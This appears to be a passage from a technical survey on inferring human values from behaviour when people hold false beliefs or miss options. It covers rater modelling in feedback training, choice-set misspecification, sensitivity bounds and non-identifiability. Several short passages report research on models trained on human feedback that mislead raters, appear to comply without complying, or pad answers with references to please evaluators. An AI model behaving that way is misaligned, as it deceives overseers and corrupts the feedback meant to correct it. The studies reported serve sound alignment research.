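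The observer also doesn't need the rater's own list of features. It can use a larger set, as long as each of her features is a weighted sum of features in that set, with the same weights for what really happened and for what she believes. Lang and Forré propose taking these features from the internal activity of a capable AI model. A second version of the model would stand in for the rater's beliefs. It could be the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy from the same training run. The observer would fit the rewards using the second version and apply them using the first.

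The proposal is untested. Its weakest point, as Lang and Forré acknowledge, is the stand-in for the rater. A model told to think like a person may write what a person would write while its internal activity still represents the security hole. The observer would then credit the rater with knowledge she lacked, which is the error the proposal was meant to avoid. An earlier copy of the model might lack some abilities, but it would not necessarily miss the same things she does.

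### Judging a sequence before it ends

Raters often see only a short stretch of what an AI does, so they have to guess what comes next. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that should quickly reach a treasure on a grid and loses 1 point for each step. In one clip, the robot takes a single step away from the treasure, to the left edge. In the other, it takes two steps towards the treasure.

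Raters who counted only the rewards in each clip would prefer the first, which totals −1, to the second, which totals −2. Most people would presumably prefer the second because the robot is getting closer to the treasure. But a rater who thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, next to the treasure, would prefer the first. An observer who knows the grid doesn't work this way, and assumes the rater knows this too, would infer that she wants the robot at the left edge.

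Marklund and Van Roy propose that raters score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ + V(s_T)

The first terms are the rewards in the clip, and V(s_T) is the reward the rater expects after the clip's last state. The formula has the same form as a shallow planner's estimate of an action's value. The observer fits r and V together without assuming that V is right.

It can separate reward from expectation because reward counts in every square the robot passes through, while expectation counts only in the square where the clip ends. If two clips end in the same square, V is the same for both and cancels out. A rater with the false belief will like clips that end at the left edge, but she won't prefer a clip that passes through it to an equally long one that avoids it and ends in the same square. We can therefore tell from her answers that she values the left edge only for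 where she thinks it leads. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions on how she imagines the future, if r and V together reproduce all her preferences between clips, then r ranks complete futures as she does.

They tested the method on two simulated raters who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on rewards that ran from 0 to 1. In this test the two clips in each pair ended in different squares, and learning was faster when they always ended in the same one.

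The method also depends on how raters judge. They might instead ask how good each move was compared with the best one available, a measure called the *advantage*. The table shows whether an observer that knows how the world really works would, given unlimited comparisons, infer a reward function that matches the rater's goals.

| What the rater judges by | Observer assumes rewards in the clip | Observer assumes advantage | Observer assumes bootstrapped return |
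|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advantage, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The safest choice is to assume that a rater judges clips by bootstrapped return, but this assumption fails if she judges each move by its advantage and has false beliefs. Her beliefs then affect the score of every step, so the observer can't account for them only at the end of the clip. Someone who marks each step of an AI's work as sensible or not may well be judging by advantage.

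Marklund and Van Roy assume that the rater sees everything in the clip, while the CUDA rater has to guess what happened in the log. The two problems can occur together. If the rater can't see how the clips end, choosing clips with the same ending won't cancel out her expectations, because her computer may be in different states even when the last lines of two logs are identical. Marklund and Van Roy suggest that later work combine the two models.

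### What human raters miss

The raters in these calculations are hypothetical. Lang and Forré mention one study of real raters, in which Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) found that language models trained on human feedback could mislead people with little time or expertise into overestimating how well the models answered questions and wrote programs.

Some visible features of an answer can mislead raters. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) sometimes rewarded answers for being fluent, long and seemingly complete, and these qualities helped factual errors go unnoticed. The number of references also strongly influenced evaluators' satisfaction, even when the references were of doubtful quality. Training an AI on such judgments would give it an incentive to add references whether or not they supported its claims.

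Raters can also fail to recognise good behaviour. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read transcripts and judged whether an AI had followed instructions about how to do its work or only appeared to. Their majority vote did not correctly identify any of the 15 responses that had complied. The researchers deliberately made the task hard and the sample is small, but overjustification can arise when raters miss good behaviour in this way. If they can't recognise honest work from the text, training may favour appearing to comply over actually complying.

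*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) provides the clearest link between raters' oversights and the learned reward, and measures the two separately. In the first experiment, people compared texts, and the experimenter then secretly swapped some of their preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. They overlooked changes to their own choices, not something an AI had done, so the result is mainly evidence that many such preferences are weak or made up on the spot.

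In another experiment, Wu corrupted the labels used to train reward models. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half, and the usual measure of accuracy hardly changed. This is plausible because, if 100 labels all favour A over B, reversing 25 of them cuts A's lead from 100 to 50 but still leaves A ahead.

That tolerance is reassuring only if the errors are scattered across different kinds of comparisons. Suppose hidden failures occur in 1% of comparisons and every rater misses them. Then 99% of the labels are right, far better than in Wu's experiment, but the labels are wrong in every comparison with a hidden failure. Adding more raters with the same view of the log would only make the observer more confident in the wrong answer.

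### Showing raters more

Companies could try to make raters' beliefs more accurate instead of modelling them. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments of partial logs with a few expensive judgments of complete logs. Raters could also question the AI about what it did, though nobody yet knows how to ensure its answers are true.

Other researchers want AI systems to help raters find problems. Lang and Forré cite evidence that critiques written by a model help people find flaws they would otherwise have missed in summaries. Because the critic may also be wrong, some propose having a second AI criticise the first, which leads to a debate between the two AIs, judged by a human. In experiments, training the debaters to be persuasive made judges better at identifying the truth.

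Raters who get assistance also have to check it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI panel's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. The experts caught 44% of these errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so they often seemed to recognise a problem without acting on it. An observer who saw only their final ratings would miss some of what they had noticed.

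Experiments can also help decide how much of an assistant's work to show raters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a fact-checking study that gave separate groups of raters eight different selections from an AI assistant's output, such as its confidence in its verdict, to see how each selection affected the raters' accuracy.

Giving raters more information is the better remedy when it is easy to do. In the CUDA example, the observer can't work out how the rater values the two kinds of success even by knowing exactly what she believes, but could learn it from her answers if the log recorded whether the error messages were on. In the NumPy example, the rater doesn't want the longer log, and modelling her belief spares her from reading it. The two remedies work best together for a security hole that most raters would miss even with the whole program in front of them. The observer could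 learn how much raters mind such holes by giving them a critic's help on a few programs, then use a model of what they usually overlook to correct their scores on the rest.

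## What a wrong guess about ignorance does to inferred values

An observer who tries to allow for what a person overlooked can overestimate or underestimate what she knew. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) studied both errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a woman buys peanuts in a shop that sells two packs, the cheaper of which contains more. She notices only the expensive pack, because of its flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes she compared the two concludes that she prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

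A person's *choice set* is the set of options she really chooses from. In the noisy-rational formula, the sum runs over these options. *Choice set misspecification* means that the observer uses the wrong choice set.

### Five ways to get the list wrong

Suppose a shelf holds packs of the same size at £2, £3, £4 and £5. The shopper is thrifty, so each extra pound makes a pack worth 1 less to her. If she liked spending, each extra pound would make a pack worth 1 more to her. The observer starts out thinking these two possibilities are equally likely. The table shows how sure the observer becomes that she is thrifty when β is 1.

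| Class | Packs she considered | Packs the observer assumes | She buys | Thrifty, using her list | Thrifty, using the assumed list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | £2, £3, £4 | £2, £3 | £2 | 88% | 73% |
| A2 | £2, £3 | £2, £3, £4 | £2 | 73% | 88% |
| A3 | £2, £3 | £2, £4 | £2 | 73% | 88% |
| B2 | £4, £5 | £2, £3, £4, £5 | £4 | 73% | 27% |
| B3 | £4, £5 | £2, £3, £4 | £4 | 73% | 12% |

The letter A means she considered the best pack on either list, and B means she missed it. The number is 1 if the observer's list is too short, 2 if it is too long, and 3 if it leaves out packs she considered and includes packs she didn't. B1 can't occur, because a list of only packs she considered can't include a better one she missed. Freedman and colleagues also set aside the case where she considered the best pack but the observer's list lacks it, because she would buy that pack and the observer would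 know at once that the list was wrong.

In A2, the observer wrongly assumes that the shopper saw a £4 pack and turned it down. She would have turned it down if she had seen it, so the mistake brings the observer's estimate of her values closer to the truth.

In B3 the observer becomes 88% sure of the opposite of the truth, because she bought the most expensive pack on its list. In B2 the observer also knows that she turned down the £5 pack, which is some evidence of thrift, so the error is smaller. Freedman and colleagues find that inferences are worst when the person's choice is the worst option on the observer's list. They point out that this can't happen in B2 if the person considered at least two options of different value. The peanut shopper's case belongs to B2, but she considered only one option, so she rejected nothing that the robot could learn from. The same is true of the woman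 who knows about only one café.

### What the errors cost in simulated grids

Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in four simulated 20 × 20 grids. A walker earns 2 points for getting from one corner to the opposite one in at most 35 steps. The observer knows this but has to infer how she feels about crossing lava and about each extra step. For each class, the researchers drew 24 random pairs of route lists. The walker demonstrated the best route on her list, and the observer interpreted it using the other list.

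*Regret* is how much true reward the observer loses by acting on this inference instead of the one it would have made with the walker's own list. It is negative when the wrong list happens to lead to a better plan.

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (list too short) | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 (list too long) | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 (wrong both ways) | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 (list too long, best route missed) | 0.228 | 0.64 |
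| B3 (wrong both ways, best route missed) | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong list often made no difference to what the observer did next. The means for the three A classes are too close to zero to tell apart with 24 cases each. The mean for B3 depends heavily on one case with a regret of 24.7. Without that case it would be about 1.07, still almost five times the mean for B2.

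In one B3 example, the walker considers only two poor routes and takes the one with slightly less lava. The observer's list contains her route and several others that are shorter and cross less lava. The observer concludes that she wants to walk as far as possible through as much lava as possible, though she dislikes both. When the list also includes the route she rejected, the observer correctly infers that she dislikes lava but still thinks she enjoys long walks.

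Real people don't overlook routes at random, so the researchers also tried a more natural oversight in a fifth grid. The walker considered only routes that ended at the goal, perhaps because people take "goal" to mean "end". The observer's list had one more route, which avoided the lava altogether but didn't end at the goal. This difference led to a regret of 0.666, about three times the average for B2.

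### Which error makes an observer overconfident

Freedman and colleagues also subtracted the observer's uncertainty with the wrong list from its uncertainty with the right one, so a positive number should mean that the wrong list made the observer overconfident. They report averages of 0.256 for A1 and −0.256 for A2, and conclude that an observer tends to become overconfident when its list is too short.

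These signs are probably reversed. On the peanut shelf, the short list in A1 lowers the observer's confidence from 88% to 73%, and the long list in A2 raises it from 73% to 88%. So overconfidence should usually come from assuming she considered too much.

### When the errors cancel out

The averages for A1 and A2 are exact opposites because swapping the two lists turns one class into the other. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that the average regret is exactly zero if each pair of lists is as likely to occur in one order as in the other and the person would make the same choice from either list. Under these conditions, every case in which the wrong list leaves the observer worse off has an equally likely mirror image in which it leaves the observer better off by the same amount.

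Ordinary ignorance breaks both assumptions. An observer who can see the whole shelf will much more often assume that the shopper knew of too many options than too few, so the two orders aren't equally likely. A shopper who missed the best pack would also have chosen differently if she had seen it. The theorem is a good reason not to treat every wrong list as harmful, but it doesn't apply to the peanut shopper.

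Freedman and colleagues suggest that observers should err on the side of a long list. This makes A2, which is harmless or even helpful, more likely and B3, the most harmful class, less likely. On their averages this looks like good advice, since B2 does about a ninth as much harm as B3.

The peanut shelf example shows that the advice can fail when a longer list includes better options that the shopper never saw. Adding the £5 pack to the observer's list improves the inference from 12% to 27%, because the shopper considered that worse option and rejected it. But if the shelf also holds a £1 pack that she missed, and the observer assumes she saw all five packs, the inference falls back to 12%.

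An observer can consider more than one list of the packs she might have seen. If it gives even odds to her having seen all four packs or only the two expensive ones, it is 62% sure that she is thrifty. Joint inference is the same remedy in the bakery mazes, where an observer certain that the walker saw every entrance inferred the reverse of her true preference.

### Assuming ignorance she did not have

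The opposite mistake is often milder. In the coffee example, an observer who wrongly thinks a woman doesn't know about café B learns nothing about her preference from her visits to A. The observer stays at even odds when it could have reached 90%, and it may keep telling her about a café she has already tried and disliked. If she ever goes to B, the observer finds out that she knew about it.

Wrongly assuming that someone has a false belief about what an option leads to can do much more damage than wrongly assuming that they are unaware of some options. Suppose a woman picks up a bag of decaffeinated coffee because she wants decaf. An observer who thinks she mistook it for ordinary coffee concludes that she wants caffeine. If she gets what she wants 90% of the time, a correct observer would be 90% sure that she prefers decaf, while the mistaken observer would be 90% sure of the opposite.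 Seeing her pick up more bags of decaf would make the mistaken observer even surer, as long as it kept assuming that she misreads the label.

An observer who readily assumes that people are mistaken can explain away almost any choice. Correcting for ignorance by default is therefore risky, even though the usual error is to overlook it.

### A bound on the cost of wrong dynamics

A choice set either includes an option or leaves it out, whereas beliefs about dynamics can be wrong by degrees. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, limit how much such an error can cost. They consider an observer that learns from an expert whose world works differently from its own, such as a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a car with different handling. The observer tries to spend the same share of its time in each state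 as the expert did. Compared with an observer whose expert shared its dynamics, it loses at most

loss ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × gap

R_max is the size of the largest reward or penalty in any state. For each state and action, the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities for what happens next add up to a total between 0 and 2. The gap is the largest of these totals.

Rane and colleagues apply this bound to construals by replacing the expert's dynamics with the demonstrator's simplified dynamics. They use it to explain why an observer might think that someone standing in a bike lane wants a bicycle to hit her, when she has not noticed the lane. The two situations aren't quite the same, because the expert in the other car does experience different dynamics, while the woman in the bike lane misjudges the world she is in.

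The bound grows quickly with the planning horizon. If γ is 0.9, then 1/(1 − γ)² is 100, and if γ is 0.99, it is 10,000. But no two plans can differ by more than 2 × R_max / (1 − γ), the difference between getting the best possible reward for ever and getting the worst. With γ at 0.9 and R_max at 1, the numbers look like this:

| Her mistake | Gap | Bound on the loss | Most that anyone could lose |
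|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks ice never makes the car slide, when it does 5% of the time | 0.1 | 9 | 20 |
| Thinks ice makes it slide 5% of the time, when it does 40% of the time | 0.7 | 63 | 20 |
| Thinks an unlocked door is locked | 2 | 180 | 20 |

For the last two mistakes, the bound is larger than the largest possible loss, so it is uninformative. At a γ of 0.99, it is informative only if none of her probabilities is off by more than about one percentage point. When someone has missed a door completely, we can't use the bound to tell whether the damage will be large or small.

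Viano and colleagues call their bound tight and give an example to support this. An action always takes the observer to a good place, which earns 1 point per step forever. The same action takes the expert there only 90% of the time, and otherwise to a bad place, which loses 1 point per step. The observer copies how often the expert ended up in each place, so it treats the expert's accidents as intended and goes to the bad place on purpose 10% of the time. With γ at 0.9, it loses 1.8 points by doing this, while the bound allows a loss of 18. The loss grows in proportion to the gap, as the bound does, but is only a tenth as large.

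The bound also covers only the observer's losses in the setting where it learned. An observer that copies the woman's walk to café A loses as much as she does by missing B, even if it has completely misjudged her taste. As in the earlier spinach example, the misjudgment may lead to a larger loss in a new setting.

To reduce the loss, Viano and colleagues train the observer as if an opponent sometimes took control and made the worst possible move. In simulated grids with different amounts of random movement, the standard method did worse as the gap between the observer's world and the expert's grew, while the new method stayed close to the best possible. It did slightly worse than the standard method in some tests with little or no gap. The researchers recommend giving the opponent control with a probability of about half the gap. For the door that she thinks is locked, the gap is 2, so the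 opponent would always be in control. The method therefore suits a world that is slightly more slippery than someone thinks, but not one with a door she doesn't know about.

### How accurate a model of a person has to be

Wrong dynamics are one of many possible errors in an observer's model of a person. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors of any kind can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its *divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is zero for a perfect model. The divergence is the average, over her actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of each action's real probability to the probability the model assumed.

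Their first, discouraging result applies to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel. For any recordings and any model, they can describe a person whose behaviour the model matches almost perfectly, but whose rewards the observer gets badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

The construction gives this person a special liking for exactly the actions in the recordings. If the recordings show her turning the wheel by 31.7 degrees, she loves turning it by 31.69 to 31.71 degrees. That range is so narrow that it barely affects the divergence, but all the observer's evidence falls inside it. As Hong and colleagues say, such a person is unlikely to exist. Her bias would have to match whatever the researchers happened to record.

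Their second result rules out such people by assuming that behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. Roughly, once an action has become less likely as a reward rises, it can't become more likely again as the reward rises further. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

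The average is over the states she visits. The constant c is larger when her actions depend more sharply on her rewards and so reveal more about them. If the assumption holds, a better model of the person guarantees a smaller upper bound on the error. The assumption can fail even for sensible behaviour. In a small maze that Hong and colleagues describe, going up is the best first move when the goal is worth less than 4 or more than 6, but not when its value is in between.

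For wrong dynamics, they show the divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × R_max / (1 − γ)² times the gap. This bound is even looser than the one from Viano and colleagues. The grids that Hong and colleagues tested had five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a γ of 0.98, so the multiplier is 75,000. If a person thinks the chance of an unintended move is 20% when it is really 30%, the bound allows a divergence of 15,000. For comparison, a model that gave each of the person's actions a probability of 1 in 22,000 would have a divergence of only 10.

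The measured errors were much milder. In the grids, a person could go to a distant goal past dangerous lava or settle for a nearer stopping place worth less. A person who underestimates the risk of unintended moves heads for the goal too readily, so an observer who assumes she knows the risk tends to overestimate what the goal is worth to her. As her mistake grew, the error in the inferred reward grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The same was true when she was short-sighted instead, and for simulated players in a version of Lunar Lander who misjudged the craft's sideways acceleration or were still learning the game.

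Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to crash before moving far enough sideways, apparently because they misjudged gravity. The observer had to infer where the landing pad was. It started with a model of a nearly perfect player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation program. The observer located the pad more accurately as the model came closer to real behaviour.

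This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. Mixing in an imitation of the players corrects for all their biases at once, whereas a researcher who corrects for one bias usually leaves others that it may have been cancelling out. The observer also had only one number to infer in each experiment, either the value of the goal or the position of the pad. Its estimate could be too high or too low, but it couldn't include a motive the players didn't have, such as a liking for flashy packaging.

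### One missed door among a hundred junctions

An average can also hide the errors that matter most here. Suppose a woman passes a hundred junctions on her walks, and her taste in coffee affects her choice at only one of them, the courtyard door. She prefers café B but doesn't know the door opens, so she always walks past. A model that assumes she knows gives her walking past a probability of 10%, so the divergence at that junction is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. If the model is perfect everywhere else, its average divergence is only 0.023, which is an excellent score for a model that gets her taste in coffee backwards.

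This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Hong and colleagues require her behaviour to depend on her rewards in every state, and at the other ninety-nine junctions her taste in coffee doesn't affect what she does. Even if the requirement only had to hold on average, c would be about a hundred times smaller than at the door alone, and the bound about a hundred times looser.

### Why the worst case stays bad

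In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate found that no error in the dynamics, however small, is guaranteed to do little harm. They had expected small errors to matter little.

Skalse and Abate measure how far apart two reward functions are on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the two rank all possible plans in the same order, and 1 if they rank them in the opposite order. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart, as are almost all pairs. They prove that if the observer has the dynamics even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 from the true one. In the worst case, it does no better than an observer that picked a reward function at random. They prove the same for a wrong discount γ.

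To see how a tiny error can matter so much, suppose a driver thinks ice makes her car slide 5% of the time, when the true figure is 6%. Here are two possible sets of rewards for crossing it:

| | No slide | Slide | Average if 5% slide | Average if 6% slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second set | 11 | −189 | 1 | −1 |

An observer can't tell from the driver's behavior which set is hers, because with either one she would believe that crossing is worth 1 point on average and would drive the same way. At the true rate, though, crossing is a bad idea under the second set.

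Skalse and Abate give a similar example on a grid. A person thinks the floor is slippery, so that if she steps right, she is equally likely to move straight right, up and right, or down and right. In reality she always moves straight right. One reward function might give 1 point for each of the three outcomes, and another might give −1 for moving straight and 2 for either diagonal. Stepping right averages 1 point under both if the floor is slippery. On the real floor it earns 1 point under the first and −1 under the second, so whether she should step right depends on which reward function is hers.

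Much of this ambiguity would remain even if the observer knew exactly what the person believed. Knowing that the driver expected to slide 5% of the time, the observer would still see the same driving under both sets of rewards. Knowing something about the rewards themselves would help. If no reward or penalty can be larger than 10, an error of one percentage point changes the average value of crossing by at most 0.2 points, which could change the best plan only where two options are nearly tied. Skalse and Abate mention restricting the possible rewards as one way to get around their results, but they warn that the restricted set must still contain the true reward function.

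The same limit helps little in the courtyard door example. If being inside could be worth anything from −10 to 10, the woman's belief that she can't get in leaves every value in that range possible. Reasonable limits on rewards make small errors in dynamics fairly safe, but they don't protect an observer from a complete oversight.

Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour itself can reverse the inferred reward. Suppose one woman goes to café A on 50.1% of mornings and another on 49.9%. Their preferences are opposite, so the distance between their reward functions is 1, but a tiny error is enough to mistake one woman's behaviour for the other's. If the choice of café were all she cared about, the mistake would do either woman almost no harm, because she is nearly indifferent. The distance doesn't depend on how strong a preference is, so the error counts as a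 complete reversal. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve the problem, since a woman can get a large reward whichever café she chooses and still have only a tiny preference between them.

### Reconciling the two kinds of result

Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences, while Skalse and Abate conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is highly sensitive to error. *Supervised Reward Inference* cites work by both groups as evidence that reward inference can be "highly brittle", although that is not the point Hong and colleagues wanted to make.

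The theorems concern different questions, so they don't conflict. Skalse and Abate look for a guarantee that holds for every possible reward function, so a single bad pair breaks it. They say that an observer might still do well for most rewards, and that a more probabilistic analysis would suit cases where some rewards are known to be more likely. Hong and colleagues instead averaged over the recordings a person might produce, and tested a few natural biases.

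Skalse and Abate have two fair objections to the more hopeful result. The result assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. It also measures error by the numerical difference between rewards, but two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank plans in the opposite order. Even so, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they cite the simulations in *Human irrationality* as confirming that the error can shrink as the model improves. A sensible conclusion is that improving a model usually helps, but that nobody can tell from its overall accuracy whether a particular inferred value is right.

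Two papers from 2026 extend the more hopeful results under further assumptions. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) concerns learning from people's comparisons when part of the world's state is hidden and the model of the dynamics is inexact. With suitable settings, the upper bound on the resulting bias shrinks with the square root of the average error in beliefs about the hidden state. Halving the bound therefore requires reducing that error to a quarter, which is slow progress, but small errors do limited harm.

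An appendix to *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers experts who are slightly mistaken about the goal of a task, or more or less erratic than the observer thinks. In these cases, the reward the observer learns works in new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour would, apart from the usual error from limited data. The proof requires that a reward function close to the true one would explain what the expert did. A driver who slightly misjudges the value of arriving early meets this condition. A woman who loves café B but walks past its door every morning because she doesn't know it is there probably doesn't. If the observer thinks she knows about the door, only rewards under which she prefers café A would explain her walk.

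## Telling what a person missed from what she did not want

A woman who doesn't know that the courtyard door opens takes the same walk to café A as a woman who doesn't care for café B, so an observer can't tell them apart from that walk alone. The observers that separated ignorance from distaste all had more information. In the bakery mazes, the joint observer had one maze in which the walker believed she could reach both goals. The observer of the drivers on ice already knew how much they wanted to avoid hitting a cone, and the observer of the code raters needed a program with a security hole that the rater had noticed.

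### A second coffee

Suppose, as before, that the woman is equally likely to prefer either café and picks her favourite 90% of the time when she knows about both. She goes to A while the door is shut. The next morning, someone has propped the door open, and she goes to B. The table shows the probability that she prefers B for different values of the observer's initial estimate of the chance that she didn't know about the door. The last column shows this probability if she goes to A again instead.

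| Initial chance that she did not know | After A, door shut | Then B, door open | Then A again, door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (noisy-rational observer) | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 10% | 17% | 65% | 2% |
| 50% | 37% | 84% | 6% |
| 90% | 48% | 89% | 9% |

The noisy-rational observer ends at 50% because it counts one visit to each café, and the two cancel out however careless it assumes she is. Lowering β let this observer match the other's 37% after the first coffee, but no value of β would bring it to 84% after the second.

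An observer that allows for ignorance gives the first visit less weight, because a woman who thought A was the only café would have gone there anyway. If the observer starts with a 50% chance that she didn't know about the door, that chance has risen to 67% before the second coffee and rises to 85% after it.

These figures assume that she sees the open door and realises she can get coffee there. They also assume that her tastes haven't changed overnight and that she isn't going to A out of habit or trying B out of curiosity. If half the women who have just discovered a café try it once out of curiosity, whatever their tastes, the 84% falls to 62%.

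She may also have known all along that the door was unlocked, but disliked walking through a closed door into somebody's courtyard. In that case she would go to A when the door is shut and to B when it is open, just as she would if she hadn't known. A better test is to leave the door shut and have a friend mention that it is unlocked. If she didn't know, she can now go to B, but if she dislikes closed doors, she will probably still go to A. The friend's remark would also remind her if she knew about the door but had left it out of her plan, so this test can't distinguish forgetting from never having known.

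### Any values can fit any behaviour

Some rival explanations fit the results of every such test. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p. The planner is whatever turns her values into behaviour, including her beliefs, biases and lapses, so p(R) is the policy she follows. They assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every possible situation and only has to work out which p and R produced that policy.

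Without further assumptions, her reward function R could be anything, because for any R there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly her behaviour.

That planner is easy to dismiss as a trick. Another construction keeps all the structure of a sensible explanation and turns it upside down. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then plans as p would. If its rewards are already reversed, the two reversals cancel out:

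−p(−R) = p(R)

Suppose the woman values B's coffee at 10, A's at 6 and staying at home at 0, and goes to the best place she knows of. A second woman values them at −10, −6 and 0, and goes to the worst place she knows of. Both go to A while they think B's door is locked, and both go to B once they learn that it isn't. If the first woman thanks the friend who told her, so does the second, because thanking people is also behaviour.

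This ambiguity is worse than the usual kind in inverse reinforcement learning. If a person always acts optimally, watching her in enough different environments can narrow down her rewards. But the upside-down explanation agrees with the ordinary one in every environment, so no amount of watching can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann add that an observer with no assumptions about the planner can't choose a safe action either. Whatever it does on her behalf will be at least half as bad as the worst possible choice under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

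### Why simplicity does not help

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The program for the upside-down explanation is only slightly longer than the program for the ordinary one, because it just needs an added instruction to reverse the signs twice.

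Other explanations are probably shorter than either. Any planner and reward function together generate the person's behaviour, so a program for them can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Three useless explanations come close to that minimum:

- She wants nothing, and simply behaves this way.
- She gets 1 point for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
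- She loses 1 point for whatever she does, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations adds only a line or two to the program for her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible explanation has to be longer, because it must say how far each action departs from what she wants. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation of a shopper's behaviour would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, but the upside-down explanation doesn't depend on it, because it would be almost as simple as the sensible one even if the sensible one were the simplest of all.

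Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. A programmer could invent a language in which the right explanation is the shortest, but she would need to know the right explanation first. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered counting a program's running time, and limiting the length of the planner or the reward function separately. Neither change ruled out the useless explanations, because in each of them either the planner or the reward function is trivial.

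An observer therefore needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. People must share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

The open door is still a useful test despite the theorem. Ordinary ignorance and ordinary distaste predict different behaviour when the door opens, so the test can tell them apart if the observer has already ruled out people who seek what they hate. The observer also has to rule out a less bizarre possibility, that the woman disliked B's coffee until she learned she could get it and has liked it ever since. This explains both mornings as well as ignorance does. Almost everyone would reject it because they assume that learning about a door doesn't change a person's taste in coffee, but her behaviour on the two mornings is not evidence for that assumption.

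*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares such explanations to physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, so no data can favour one over the other and either will do for prediction. But the choice matters to someone who wants to do the woman a favour, because bringing her a coffee from B would please her if one explanation is right and upset her if the other is.

### What stays hidden when the planner is known

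Suppose the woman is noisily rational, as the observer assumes, and the observer knows β and exactly what she believes about the street. Different reward functions would still explain her behaviour equally well. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

One group of ties comes from *potential shaping*, which adds a bonus for arriving somewhere and takes it back on leaving:

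R′(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γ Φ(s') − Φ(s)

Here Φ can give each place any number. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ is 5 at a street corner and 0 everywhere else. Walking to the corner then adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her reward. Leaving it subtracts 5 one step later, which is discounted to 4.5 when she sets out. The two always cancel, so we can't tell from her behaviour whether she enjoys arriving at the corner and dislikes leaving it, or doesn't care about either.

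This tie is harmless as long as the street stays the same. Rawat and Rust point out that it can lead to wrong predictions when the dynamics change, if the observer attaches rewards to actions rather than to where they lead. Suppose a diversion takes people who walk on past the newsagent's straight to the square instead of to the corner. Under the inferred reward, she still gets 4.5 for walking on, but she no longer passes the corner, where she would have lost it. The observer would therefore predict that she will become fond of that route.

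Other ties arise because behaviour depends only on the average reward of an action's possible outcomes, as with the two drivers who differed in how much they minded a slide. Skalse and colleagues note that an outcome that never happens can therefore have any reward without changing behaviour. Getting into the courtyard is such an outcome for a woman who thinks the door is locked.

Skalse and colleagues also prove a more general result for reward functions that can depend on where an action leads. Wherever a new environment's dynamics differ from those behind the behaviour, we can choose any average value for each action, and some reward function will give those values and still fit the behaviour perfectly. If we treat the woman's beliefs as the old environment and the real street as the new one, her behaviour is consistent with any value for pushing the door.

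Inferring the woman's beliefs as well as her rewards adds many more unknowns. On a street with ten places and three possible actions in each, an observer who knew her behaviour completely would have 20 independent numbers, two probabilities for each place. By the formula in Rawat and Rust, her rewards, beliefs and discount factor amount to about 300 unknown numbers.

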